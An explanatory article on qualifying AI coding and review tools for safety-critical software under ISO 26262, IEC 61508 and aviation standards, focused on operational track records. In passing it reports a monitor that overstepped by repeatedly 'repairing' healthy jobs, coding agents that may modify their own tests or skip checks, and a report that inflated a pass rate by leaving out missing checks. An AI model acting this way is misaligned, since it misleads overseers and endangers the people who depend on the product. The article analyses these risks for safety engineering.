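# Qualifying AI development tools for safety-relevant work through operational track records

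## Why development tools need to be trusted, and what AI changes

Tool qualification means producing evidence that engineers can rely on a development tool for a stated use in a safety-relevant project. Development tools are the programs people use to build a product, such as compilers, code generators, test programs and analysers. Most of them are not part of the finished product, but their faults can still affect it. A compiler fault, for example, can introduce an error into a car's braking software. Industries in which software errors can injure people therefore have rules on when a project may rely on a tool and what evidence the project must provide.

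One accepted kind of evidence is the tool's operational track record, which documents how much it has been used in real work, under what conditions, and what errors were found. Engineers have long used such records to argue for trusting compilers. Language models now also write, test and review code, and the same argument can be made for them.

### How a tool that never ships can do harm

The controller of an electronic brake might receive the pedal position from a sensor as a number from 0 to 100 and look up the matching brake pressure in a table with 101 entries. A damaged sensor could report 130, so the design includes a range check that treats any value outside 0 to 100 as a sensor fault and switches the controller to a safe fallback. Such checks are ordinary practice. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association,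 gives a range check on input data as its example of a software mechanism for detecting errors.

Suppose that engineers draw this design as a model and a code generator turns the model into C code. If a fault in the generator makes it drop the range check, the software will read past the end of the table when the sensor breaks and use whatever number is in that part of memory as a brake pressure. The tool has inserted an error that an engineer could not find by checking the model again, because the design is correct.

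Now suppose that an engineer writes this part of the code by hand and forgets the check. The project runs a static analyser, a program that examines code without executing it, partly to find reads outside a table. The analyser is itself faulty and reports nothing, so an error it did not introduce stays in the product. ZVEI works through the same pair of cases, a generator that mistranslates a model and an analyser that overlooks an out-of-bounds access. The analyser's miss is dangerous because the other tests do not focus on this class of error, so no later step makes up for it.

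The safety standards recognise two kinds of tool error, in which a tool either inserts an error or fails to reveal one. *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a set of slides from the certification company UL Solutions, names an optimising compiler as a tool that can insert errors. Static analysers, test harness generators and programs that measure test coverage can only miss them.

The same distinction applies to AI tools. An AI coding tool uses a language model to write or change code, configuration or other parts of the product. An AI evaluation tool uses a language model to test, review or grade work, so it can miss an error but not insert one. A tool's category depends on its permissions, whatever its vendor calls it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a healthcare practice's business platform that an operator without software training built through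 coding agents, which are programs that let a language model propose an action, carry it out and continue from the result. One monitor on that platform mistook legitimate long-running jobs for failures and repeatedly tried to repair them, which disrupted operations. A project has to treat a checker that can also make repairs as a tool that can insert errors, not only miss them.

### Faults that sit in every copy

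Engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic faults. Random hardware failures come from wear and physical damage, and occur unpredictably in one device at a time. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes systematic faults as errors in specification, design or data entry that make a system fail whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions arises. Tool errors are systematic faults, and EL-Sayed's table of causes lists supporting software tools only in that category.

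A missing range check affects every car in the series, whereas a worn relay fails in only one. Each car will misbehave in the same way once its sensor reports 130. A second controller running the same software gives no protection against this, because it will produce the same error at the same moment.

According to an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2022), designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures but had to turn to systematic ones as systems grew more complex. The overview draws on a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents in which control systems failed. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%, so roughly two thirds of the failures originated before the system entered service. These figures show why safety engineers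 care so much about what happens during development. However, the sample is small and limited to chemical plants and machinery, and the study sorted incidents by project phase, so it gives no figure for tools.

The effort a project must put into avoiding systematic faults depends on how much its safety functions must reduce risk. A safety function is a specific action that prevents a harmful event, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Each function has a safety integrity level (SIL), which grades how dependable it must be. SIL 1 means reducing a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level multiplies that range by ten, up to a factor of 100,000 at the top of SIL 4. In an IEC example, an accident would kill one person about every 10 years, and a safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80 lengthens that interval to 10 × 80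 = 800 years without making the accident less severe. Road vehicles use corresponding automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest.

Engineers can calculate whether a hardware design reaches its level from the failure rates of its parts. Software has no such rates, and EL-Sayed describes its assessment as qualitative. In practice, a higher level means stricter development methods and closer attention to the tools. In his example, a clean report from a static analyser does not show that the compiler turned the source code into correct binary code.

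### The standards and the routes they accept

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable systems, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. ISO 26262 is the standard for road vehicles. In aviation, DO-178C sets the objectives for airborne software, and its companion DO-330 sets them for tools. EN 50716 covers railway software and has replaced EN 50128, which many lists still include.

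The software part of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and that edition will add new requirements for development tools. The scope of the standard's first part will also include a clarification on artificial intelligence.

The ZVEI guideline points out that ISO 26262 is neither an EU directive nor a condition for approving a vehicle for the road. But a German manufacturer whose product injures someone may have to prove in court that it worked to the state of the art, and most contracts with suppliers of car electronics require compliance with the standard. The guideline concludes that compliance is necessary but warns that it may not be enough to make a product safe.

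A team that has to qualify a tool under ISO 26262 has four routes. The standard grades how much confidence each tool needs, and that grade and the ASIL together determine which routes are suitable.

- **Increased confidence from use:** the tool has an operational track record that supports relying on it for the planned use.
- **Evaluation of the tool's development process:** the supplier built the tool by a process that meets a recognised standard.
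- **Tool validation:** tests against written requirements show that the tool performs the functions the project will use.
- **Development to a safety standard:** the supplier built the tool itself under rules like those for safety-relevant software.

A team can also avoid qualification altogether by checking the tool's output well enough. In ZVEI's code generator example, the generator needs qualification at the highest grade if nobody checks the generated code systematically. It needs none if the project verifies all the generated code by tests, reviews and static analysis with the required coverage. The same is true if the project runs a checker made for that generator, or has a second generator produce the code independently and compares the results. The last option assumes that both generators are unlikely to fail in the same way. The exemption lasts only as long as the checks do, so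 a team that later drops the second generator to save time may lose its whole argument for skipping qualification.

This alternative is attractive for AI tools. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes a chain in which AI tools design the architecture, write code and test cases, and carry out reviews, while conventional static analysis and coverage measurement check their output. Few human interventions would remain. Slotosch describes the concept as primarily theoretical, without practical experience behind it, so there is not yet evidence from it of how many errors such checks would miss.

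### What separates AI tools from a compiler

The compiler is the natural comparison because it also took over work that people had done by hand and soon produced more than anyone could read. Ferris and Bonilla trace how people checked compilers after FORTRAN appeared in 1957 and inspecting every machine instruction became impractical. Researchers published a correctness proof for a compiler of arithmetic expressions in 1967, and the US National Bureau of Standards issued test programs in 1973. Later work introduced methods for validating each translation, compilers with a formal proof of correctness, and tools that feed random programs to several compilers and compare the results. Confidence in compilers has therefore rested on more than years of use. All of these methods depend on a language definition that fixes what a program means, and therefore what counts as a wrong translation.

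An AI coding tool has no complete specification of that kind. It starts from a request in ordinary language that leaves out much of what the engineer wants. Ferris and Bonilla add that coding agents work in surroundings that change as they act, and that the agents may modify their own tests.

The output also varies, even for the same input. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a formal verification program of that name and of attempts to combine it with language models, attributes this to random sampling of the next word, the way a server batches requests, and unannounced model updates. Engineers can switch off the sampling and fix the random seed, but the serving infrastructure may still cause some variation. According to the survey, DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 all assume that a verification tool returns the same output for the same input. This variation directly weakens a record of use, because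 an AI coding tool may fail at a task it has already solved, whereas a compiler that has translated a file correctly will do so again under the same settings.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a controlled process can tolerate a model whose output varies between runs, provided that each result is treated as authoritative only after it passes an explicit checkpoint at the exit. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it relies on the checkpoint to catch bad results, and the paper leaves to future work whether its guidelines improve real projects.

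A project may keep one compiler version for years, but language model vendors release new models within months and retire old ones. According to EL-Sayed's summary of IEC 61508, a project must qualify each new version of a support tool, which took little work when new versions were rare.

Errors from AI tools may be harder to see. Compilers can also produce wrong code silently, but *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) singles out language models' tendency to produce false but plausible output as an open challenge for safety-critical use. An old accident, retold in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), illustrates what a plausible error in code can look like. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the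 catalyst valve. The programmers had taken "controlled variables" to mean the valve setting, whereas the system engineers had meant temperature and pressure, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated.

People wrote that program, and it did what they thought the sentence meant. A reviewer who read the sentence the same way would have passed it. An AI coding tool must also translate the engineers' language into the machine's, but Shaw argues that it has less to go on, because domain knowledge and the reasons behind a design mostly go unrecorded and so never enter the training data. She also argues that the statistical foundation of language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. This objection applies most strongly to anyone seeking proof. An operational track record is itself statistical evidence, so the tool's statistical nature does not by itself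 rule the record out.

Specialists disagree about how well the existing rules handle AI development tools. Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* says that engineers can apply ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 to these tools without changing the standards, though Validas sells tool qualification and so has a commercial interest in this view. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, see substantial benefits in the tools but also a significant source of risk where safeguards are missing, and they warn against both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection. Rejecting a good tool can also reduce safety, if the tool would have caught errors that tired reviewers miss.

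An argument from use can be as short as the one in EL-Sayed's slides, where an example for a SIL 2 product justifies a compiler on the grounds that it is "highly regarded in the industry" and that the developers have used it successfully on many projects. A team could write the same today about an AI coding tool with thousands of hours of use. But "successfully" may only mean that nobody noticed a serious error. On the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied, one audit stopped running without raising any alarm, and another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so missing checks were left out of the total. Both failures would have appeared in a usage record as successful use. What, then, can many hours of apparently successful use prove about a tool with no complete specification, whose output varies, whose vendor soon replaces it, and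 whose mistakes look like competent work?

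## How standards decide how much confidence a tool needs

Standards determine how much confidence a project needs in each tool before they require evidence such as an operational track record. This depends on what damage a faulty tool could do to the product and whether another step would catch its errors. For example, a faulty code generator can make a car's brakes fail, unlike a program that formats meeting minutes.

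### The ISO 26262 procedure

ISO 26262 covers tools in Part 8, clause 11. According to *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (Conrad, Sandmann and Munier, 2011), the clause applies if a task required by the standard relies on the tool working correctly and the project does not fully examine or verify the tool's relevant output. The team then classifies the tool.

The procedure begins with tool impact (TI). The team may choose TI1 only if it can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce nor fail to detect an error in a safety-related part of the product. Otherwise the tool gets TI2. Tool error detection (TD) then grades how confident the team is that the project would prevent or detect the malfunction and the wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium and TD3 low. The checks that justify this confidence may be in the tool itself or elsewhere in the process. ZVEI's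 account of the procedure gives no percentages for "high", "medium" and "low", so the grade is a judgement that the team has to defend to an assessor.

The tool confidence level (TCL) follows from these two grades. TI1 always gives TCL1. With TI2, TD1 gives TCL1, TD2 gives TCL2 and TD3 gives TCL3. A higher TCL means that the tool needs more qualification, not that it is more trustworthy. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. The ASIL affects which qualification method the team chooses for a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, but not the TCL itself.

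Most of the work is finding out how a tool might fail. ISO 26262 prescribes what the evaluation report must contain but leaves the method largely open. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch describe the method they follow at Validas. They list the tools, identify each use of each tool, determine the tool impact, collect potential failures, assign checks to those failures and derive the tool confidence level (TCL). A real project can involve dozens of tools and hundreds of uses.

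In their example, a tool called Zip packs the product files into a release archive and could corrupt them, so this use has TI2. The team checks for corrupted contents by unpacking the archive and comparing the files with the originals, using a second tool called Diff. Corrupted file properties need a different check, a comparison of the directory listings. A good check for one failure does not help with another, so how well a use is protected depends on the failure that is least likely to be detected.

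Wildmoser and colleagues find potential failures by going through the tool's functions, such as loading and writing files, and asking what could go wrong in each. They also do it by applying guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong" to the output alone. A language model cannot easily be divided into such functions, so its potential failures have to be found from the output. For the brake function from the previous section, "too few" suggests a missing range check, "wrong" a check with a limit of 1,000 where the design has 100, and "too many" an unrequested change to another file. Each of these failures needs its own check. A description like "the AI writes bad code" is too vague to be useful because no particular check corresponds to it.

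In the Validas engineers' experience, analysing a tool's functions takes more effort than working from its output alone, but it helps if the tool turns out to need qualification, because it shows which critical functions to examine during qualification. A team that has to qualify an AI coding tool will mostly lack that guidance.

### Why the grade belongs to a use

ZVEI says that a tool's classification depends on how a project uses it within the complete development process. In its table of examples, the code generator from the previous section gets TCL3 without systematic checks and TCL1 with full verification. The table also includes a configuration management tool, which stores the versions of a project's files. This tool has TI2 because it could deliver the wrong version of a file, but it gets TCL1 if the project compares the file's checksum, a short number computed from its contents,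 with a value in an external database.

Vendors sometimes present a confidence level as a property of the tool, although it also depends on how the tool is used. QA Systems, on its page about IEC 61508, says that an independent certification body has classified its testing tool Cantata as "a Tool Confidence Level (TCL) 1 tool". But a testing tool can miss errors, so it is rated TI2 in any project that relies on it to find them. It can then be TCL1 only if something in the buyer's process would catch the errors it misses, and the certification body can only assume that such a check exists. ZVEI accepts generic analyses from vendors as a help but holds the user responsible for suitable use.

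This matters more for AI assistants than for most older tools, because a single subscription covers very different uses. An engineer may ask the same assistant to tidy up an internal newsletter, write test cases and program a controller. Editing the newsletter is TI1. The other two uses are TI2, because a badly chosen set of test cases could leave an error undetected and the assistant could insert an error into the controller code. A classification of the assistant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use and the checks. *Tool qualification considerations for tools supporting STPA* (Krauss, 2015) takes a similar approach to software for a hazard analysis method, identifying four operational scenarios and evaluating the qualification requirements in several industries.

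### One function in three workflows

Suppose an AI assistant writes the C function that converts pedal position into brake pressure, for a controller rated ASIL D. The assistant could leave out the range check, so its tool impact is TI2 regardless of how the team works. Its tool confidence level (TCL) depends on what happens to the code next.

In workflow (a), an engineer reads the function for a few minutes and approves it. The missing check is hard to notice because there is no wrong line to see, and no later step tests for it. The team has no figures on how often such a review catches this kind of error, so it can claim only low confidence. That means TD3 and TCL3, the same result as in ZVEI's table for a code generator whose output nobody tests systematically.

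In workflow (b), the team derives tests from the requirements, measures how much of the code they execute and runs a static analyser. ZVEI's full verification, which earns TD1 and TCL1, also includes reviews, so the team would need to add one or explain why the other checks are enough. The tests are essential because coverage measurement counts only existing lines, so a function with a missing range check can still reach full coverage. A test that feeds in 130 and expects the safe fallback will expose the error. If the assistant derives the tests from its own code, it may leave 130 out of the tests too, and the argument for TD1 fails. With independent tests and a review, TD1 is defensible, and the assistant needs no qualification or track record.

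In workflow (c), a second AI tool reviews the function, and nothing else checks it. ZVEI assigns TD1 to the comparable case of two redundant code generators because it assumes they are unlikely to fail in the same way. A team cannot assume this of two language models, especially if both tools use the same model. Without measurements to support that assumption, the assistant stays at TD3 and TCL3.

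The AI reviewer also needs a classification, because the project relies on it for the verification that ISO 26262 requires. It is rated TI2 because it can fail to reveal an error, and TD3 because nothing would catch the errors it misses, so it also gets TCL3. ZVEI's static analyser from the previous section gets the same grade. Lacking permission to change the code does not lower an AI evaluation tool's grade, because TI2 covers failing to detect errors as well as introducing them.

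| Workflow | Tool | TI | TD | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Light human review | AI coding tool | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| (b) Independent requirement-based tests, coverage, static analysis and a review | AI coding tool | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| (c) AI reviewer only | AI coding tool | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| (c) AI reviewer only | AI reviewer | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |

A team in workflow (c) can prepare functions with known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds nearly all of them, the team can argue for a better TD grade for the coding tool. The reviewer would remain at TCL3, because no later step checks its work. The team would then need to qualify the tool that judges code instead of the one that writes it, which may be easier because the team can test the reviewer in this way.

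### The same tools under other standards

The current edition of IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes. According to EL-Sayed, class T1 contains tools whose output cannot contribute directly or indirectly to the executable code, such as text editors. T2 tools support testing or verification and can fail to reveal defects. T3 tools produce output that can contribute to the executable code. An AI evaluation tool belongs in T2 and an AI coding tool in T3. The project needs evidence that every T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation.

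EL-Sayed criticises this scheme because the class follows from a description of the tool, without an analysis of what its errors could do. T1 tools need neither a risk analysis nor qualification. His examples of T1 include configuration control tools, which ZVEI classifies as TI2 because they can deliver the wrong file, and requirements tools that generate no code. A language model that drafts requirements fits the latter description, yet if it writes the upper limit of the pedal sensor as 1,000, a programmer who follows the requirement will put the error into the code. An assessor could avoid classifying the model as T1 by stressing the word "indirectly" in the definition, but the list of examples supports T1. EL-Sayed also objects that the requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not increase with the SIL.

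Aviation standards distinguish more finely among checking tools. DO-178C requires qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output, and it sorts these tools by three criteria. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software and that could insert an error. Criterion 2 covers verification tools whose results the team also uses to justify dropping or reducing some other activity. Criterion 3 covers other tools that could fail to detect an error within their own task. The criterion and the software level, from A (most critical) to D, determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from 1 (strictest) to 5. DO-330 sets out the objectives for each TQL.

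| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An AI coding tool whose output nobody verifies would need TQL-1 for level A software. An AI reviewer that only automates a check of coding rules would need TQL-5. If the team uses the reviewer's clean report to justify cancelling some tests, criterion 2 applies and the level rises to TQL-4.

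ISO 26262 gives the unchecked coding tool and the reviewer in workflow (c) the same grade, whereas aviation standards place them three or four levels apart. There is good reason to separate them, because a checker's miss does harm only if someone has already made an error, while a coding tool can introduce the error itself. This reason is somewhat weaker when an AI tool writes most of the code, because each dangerous error it makes is another one the checker could miss.

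### The draft third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508's software part will replace the classes T1 to T3 with a scheme closer to that of ISO 26262, described in EL-Sayed's slides of November 2024. Tool impact class 3 (TIC3) covers automated transformation or generation tools that can introduce errors into a safety function. TIC2 covers tools that are meant to detect such errors and can miss them. TIC1 covers tools whose errors have a negligible impact compared with human errors, and these need no qualification. An AI assistant that generates code and can introduce errors into a safety function is therefore TIC3 rather than TIC1, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a programmer.

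The draft defines detection by where the check takes place. TD1 means the project detects errors by checking the tool's direct input or output, TD2 means it detects them by checking data derived from these, and TD3 means it does neither. A review of AI-written C code would fall under TD1, while a test that runs the compiled program would probably fall under TD2. The location of a check is easier to establish than a "high degree of confidence", but it is a weaker indication of the check's quality, since careless and careful reviews both examine the direct output.

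The draft also includes the functional safety impact (FSI), from 1 to 4, in the classification itself. The classification gives the minimum level of tool usage for safety (TUS) for which the project must qualify the tool, shown below as in EL-Sayed's slides. A dash means the slides give no minimum.

| FSI | TIC2, TD1 | TIC2, TD2 | TIC2, TD3 | TIC3, TD1 | TIC3, TD2 | TIC3, TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
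| 1 | – | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

For an industrial controller with FSI 4, an AI coding tool whose output is not checked would need TUS 4, and an AI reviewer with no later check would need TUS 3. If the project detects the coding tool's errors in the code itself, the tool still needs TUS 1, whereas ISO 26262 would require no qualification at TCL1. At TUS 1, the draft highly recommends a usage plan with a classification and user documentation, which a team could produce for an AI tool without much difficulty. Higher levels require more evidence, and a history of use is one of the listed kinds.

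After those slides, IEC put the committee draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), to a vote from 21 February to 16 May 2025. Its binding Annex H contains a table of rules that combine the same four quantities, so the structure was still in place at that stage. IEC registered the final text on 1 June 2026 for the formal vote that closes in November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Individual values in the table may have changed since 2024, so a team should not plan a qualification around them yet.

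According to its foreword, the 2025 draft addresses artificial intelligence only by referring to outside guidance. Engineers will therefore have to classify an AI coding tool by asking the same questions they ask about a compiler.

### Autonomy as a separate grade

Two proposals from 2026 consider a model's autonomy, which these standards do not address directly. Thomas and Wagner classify engineering uses of language models by autonomy, impact and artifact observability, and compare suitable safeguards with those for conventional automation. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) use only autonomy and impact. In their scheme, autonomy ranges from supportive assistance to fully automated decisions, and impact is how severe the consequences of a wrong or misleading output could be.

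Impact resembles the tool impact of ISO 26262 combined with the ASIL. Observability is related to error detection, since nobody can detect an error in something they cannot inspect. Autonomy has no direct counterpart. A compiler does one job when somebody starts it, while a coding agent chooses its own steps, which may include the checks. *Generation and Verification* (2026), a paper on coding assistants for car software, notes that checks usually run inside a coding agent, which chooses when to run them. The paper's system therefore also offers the rule checks as a separate tool that developers can run whenever they want.

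ISO 26262 can accommodate this without a new grade. It accepts checks inside a tool, and ZVEI's table gives TD1 to a configuration management tool that finds corrupted files by comparing checksums with its own database. That comparison is a fixed part of the tool's operation. If an agent may skip its tests when it considers a change too small to test, the team cannot count those tests towards TD1 unless something outside the agent enforces them. Grading autonomy separately is still useful as a reminder to find out who decides whether a check runs.

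### Human review as a claim about detection

Under ISO 26262, having a human review an AI coding tool's output does not change the tool impact, since the tool can still insert an error. The review matters for error detection, so people who say the tool can do no harm because a human reviews its output, as they often do, are in effect claiming that the review deserves TD1. Leaving a tool out of the procedure altogether is also demanding, since Conrad and colleagues require the project to *fully* examine or verify the relevant output.

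The claim has some merit, because engineers can read C code but can hardly read the machine code that a compiler produces. AI-written code can also go through the same reviews and tests as human code. If these are good enough for an ASIL D function written by a human, it seems odd to distrust them when AI wrote the code. ZVEI's table supports this argument to the extent that the project carries out the full verification, so it does not support a project that keeps the review but drops the tests.

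Reviewers may also perform worse on AI output. ELISA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026), a set of slides from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, includes automation bias among the risks, meaning a tendency to accept what an automated system proposes. It also lists complacency that follows from false negatives, and tools that edit work products autonomously. An engineer who reads only the brake function will not see an unrequested change in another file. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) applies a systematic hazard analysis to such tools and finds risks both in the models' behaviour and in how engineers interact with them. It recommends training engineers and validating results, and calls for more empirical research. A team cannot use these lists of plausible risks to justify a better or worse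 TD grade.

A team can measure its own reviewers instead. It can plant known errors, such as missing range checks, in AI-written functions and count how many the reviewers find under normal time pressure. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 functions and makes a dangerous error in 20 of them. Reviewers who find 90% of these errors leave 2 in the code, while reviewers who find 60% leave 8, even though both groups reviewed every function. The measured rate holds only for similar conditions, so a result from 50-line changes is weak evidence for how well reviewers would do on 2,000-line changes that an engineer has to approve in a morning.

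## What a record of use must show under the standards

A team may qualify a tool rated TCL2 or TCL3 by its operational track record, which ISO 26262 calls increased confidence from use. In addition to long and apparently trouble-free use, the team must show that the earlier use resembles the planned use and that someone kept proper records of what went wrong.

### The conditions in ISO 26262

The conditions are in Part 8, clause 11. The earlier use must have had the same purpose as the planned one, with comparable use cases. A code generator may have translated hundreds of window-lifter models correctly, but if none of them contained a lookup table, those projects never exercised the part of the generator that the brake controller depends on. More projects like them would not reveal a fault in that part.

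The operating environment and the functional constraints must be comparable too. The 61508 Association's guide for software assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, warns that compiler optimisers tend to remove code that appears to have no function, and that this code may be a defensive check. A team that has always compiled with optimisation switched off therefore has no evidence that the range check in the brake software would survive with it switched on.

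ISO 26262 also requires sufficient data, which guards against generalising from two or three projects that happened to go well. It doesn't specify a number of hours or projects, so the team has to justify how much data it relies on.

The tool's specification must not have changed since the recorded use. For example, if a supplier changes the specification so that its generator no longer limits out-of-range values automatically and leaves this to the engineer, the old results apply to a different function, even though the product name is the same.

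Someone must have systematically recorded the tool's malfunctions and wrong outputs. Otherwise an empty error list could mean that the tool made no errors or that nobody wrote them down. A list with entries can be more useful than an empty one, because the team can use it to decide which functions to avoid and which checks to add.

Finally, the argument is valid only for the version of the tool that the team considered. A supplier that corrects one fault can introduce another, so ten good years with version 4 do not qualify version 5. This makes the route slow, since a team that wants a long record has to stay with an old version, as many compiler users are willing to do.

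### Why the recommendation changes with the ASIL

ISO 26262 recommends the four qualification methods to different degrees. TASKING, which sells compilers for embedded systems, summarises the recommendations as follows, with ++ for "highly recommended" and + for "recommended".

| Method | ASIL A or B, TCL2 or TCL3 | ASIL C, TCL2 | ASIL C, TCL3 | ASIL D, TCL2 or TCL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | ++ | + | + |
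| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Tool validation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Development to a safety standard | + | + | ++ | ++ |

For a tool at TCL3, the standard highly recommends a record of use at ASIL A and B but only recommends it at ASIL C and D. It recommends validation at ASIL A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. For a tool at TCL2, both recommendations change at ASIL D instead of ASIL C.

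The likely reason is that a record covers only the inputs that past projects happened to supply, in the proportions they supplied them. If a code generator mishandles a combination of settings that occurs once in 10,000 models, a company that has built 500 models has probably never encountered the error. A tester who works from the tool's requirements can produce that combination on purpose. The remaining doubt may be tolerable at ASIL A, but at ASIL D an undetected error can kill people, so the standard gives more weight to evidence that someone deliberately looked for errors. At TCL2, the project has at least medium confidence that another step would catch the error, which explains why weaker evidence remains acceptable up to ASIL C.

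A team working at ASIL D may still use a record, because the method is rated "recommended" at that level. The assessor will probably ask why the team did not choose one of the "highly recommended" methods. Combining the record with validation is the obvious way to avoid that question.

### History of use in IEC 61508

According to the 61508 Association, the current edition of IEC 61508 requires evidence for T3 tools, such as compilers and AI coding tools, and this evidence may combine validation with a history of successful use in similar environments and for similar applications. If the history covers only earlier versions of the tool, the team must rely more on validation. IEC 61508 is thus more lenient about versions than ISO 26262, since a record from earlier versions still counts, though for less.

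The guide also gives an example of how to make up for the lost weight. A team with a new compiler version can use it to rebuild an earlier version of its application, rerun the full set of tests and compare the results with those from the old compiler.

Readers of the standard disagree on whether a record of use is enough on its own. AbsInt, a vendor of analysis tools, says the evidence rests on confidence from use *or* on validation. The 61508 Association's guide refers to a suitable combination of the two and lists what the documented validation of a T3 tool must include, such as the version, the functions tested and the reasons for any failures. An assessor who follows the guide is unlikely to accept a record of use without tests.

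In the draft third edition, the weight of a record depends on the level of tool usage for safety (TUS). As EL-Sayed presented it in November 2024, the draft highly recommends evidence from usage history only at TUS 2, and recommends it at levels 1, 3 and 4. Evidence of how the supplier specified and verified the tool becomes highly recommended at TUS 3, and evidence of its architecture and module tests at TUS 4. As in ISO 26262, a record counts most where the stakes are moderate. TUS 2 would apply, for example, to an AI coding tool used for a controller with a functional safety impact of 3, if the project detects the tool's errors only in data derived from its output.

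The committee draft that IEC circulated in February 2025 still contains a clause on confidence from usage history and a table of the evidence required at each TUS, though the ratings may have changed since 2024. The draft lists usage history separately from assessing the tool in the environment where the team will use it. EL-Sayed's slides show this assessment as highly recommended from TUS 2 upwards, so a team should still try the tool in its own project even if the tool has a good history elsewhere. For guidance on artificial intelligence, the draft refers to ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/IEC TS 22440.

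### Aviation and railways

In aviation, DO-330 calls a tool's record of use its service history. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-330's guidance on service history is equivalent to DO-178C's guidance for airborne software. He thinks claiming credit for service history may still be very difficult for airborne software, but he sees a better chance for tools and describes a specific way to claim it.

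The procedure uses the difference between two of the aviation criteria. A team first qualifies a checking tool at TQL-5, the least strict level, and claims credit only for the check the tool performs. All other verification steps continue while the team records the tool's service history. If that history shows that some of the other steps never found an error, the team can propose to drop them. For software at levels A and B, this larger claim requires TQL-4, which the team reaches by supplementing the existing TQL-5 qualification with the service history.

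A record of use in which later steps check the same product is better evidence than years of use without complaints, because those steps can expose what the tool missed. This arrangement would suit an AI code reviewer well. A team could run the reviewer alongside its existing reviews and tests for a year and log every error they found in code the reviewer had passed. An empty log would support dropping one of the existing steps, provided there were errors to find and the other steps could find them.

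TQL-4 normally requires a description of all the tool's functions and some detail about its architecture. A vendor could hardly supply these for a language model, so a route based on service history is attractive. An obstacle remains, because DO-330 requires the qualification plan to explain how the team ensures that the tool is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output for the same input.

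DO-330 also lets a project reuse an earlier qualification of an unchanged tool. Pothon lists the criteria: the same or a lower TQL, the same version, and no change in the qualification data, the operational requirements or the environment. These are close to the conditions in ISO 26262, but under DO-330 the team reuses evidence from a full qualification rather than from use alone.

Railway standards resemble IEC 61508 in this respect. EN 50128 accepted a history of successful use as one of several kinds of evidence for tools that generate code, and its replacement, EN 50716, keeps the three tool classes. EL-Sayed also links EN 50128 to a means of detecting tool errors, such as redundant code, which reduces the evidence needed from the history of use.

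### "Proven in use" is a different claim

Safety engineers also use operating experience to justify software that runs in the product, such as an operating system or a communication library that a company wants to reuse from an older controller. They call this argument "proven in use". ISO 26262 covers it in a separate clause, and IEC 61508 includes it as one of three routes for pre-existing software. In aviation, service history can replace one or more objectives for such software, according to a Federal Aviation Administration report.

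The requirements are much more exact than those for tools. Under the 61508 Association's guide, the company must keep auditable records of how many copies are running. Licences sold in untraceable blocks do not count, because nobody knows whether the buyers used them. The company also needs a database of faults reported from inside and outside the company, and it must estimate the true fault rate, since users do not report every fault. The number of faults relative to the amount of use must be falling overall. If the company pools the hours of several versions, it must justify this with figures. It must then compare the result with the failure probability the SIL allows and state its confidence. For SIL 1, EL-Sayed arrives at about three million hours without a failure, at 95% confidence.

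Such a calculation makes sense for a controller, because its software can cause harm only while it is running. A code generator runs for a few seconds on an engineer's computer, and an error it inserts may not matter until years later, in somebody's car. The generator's running time therefore has no direct connection with how often the car's brakes fail. A tool's record has to count pieces of output and trace the errors found in them.

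The two arguments are easy to confuse because people use the same words for both. The 61508 Association's guide, for example, recommends programming tools with "a proven in use history of reliability" where certified ones are not available. The confusion can be serious with AI coding tools, because a function that the tool wrote this morning has no operating history, however good the tool's record is. If the tool copies an existing library into the controller, that library is pre-existing software and needs its own justification. The guide applies the same principle to compilers, whose run-time library ends up in the product and must meet the requirements for safety-related software.

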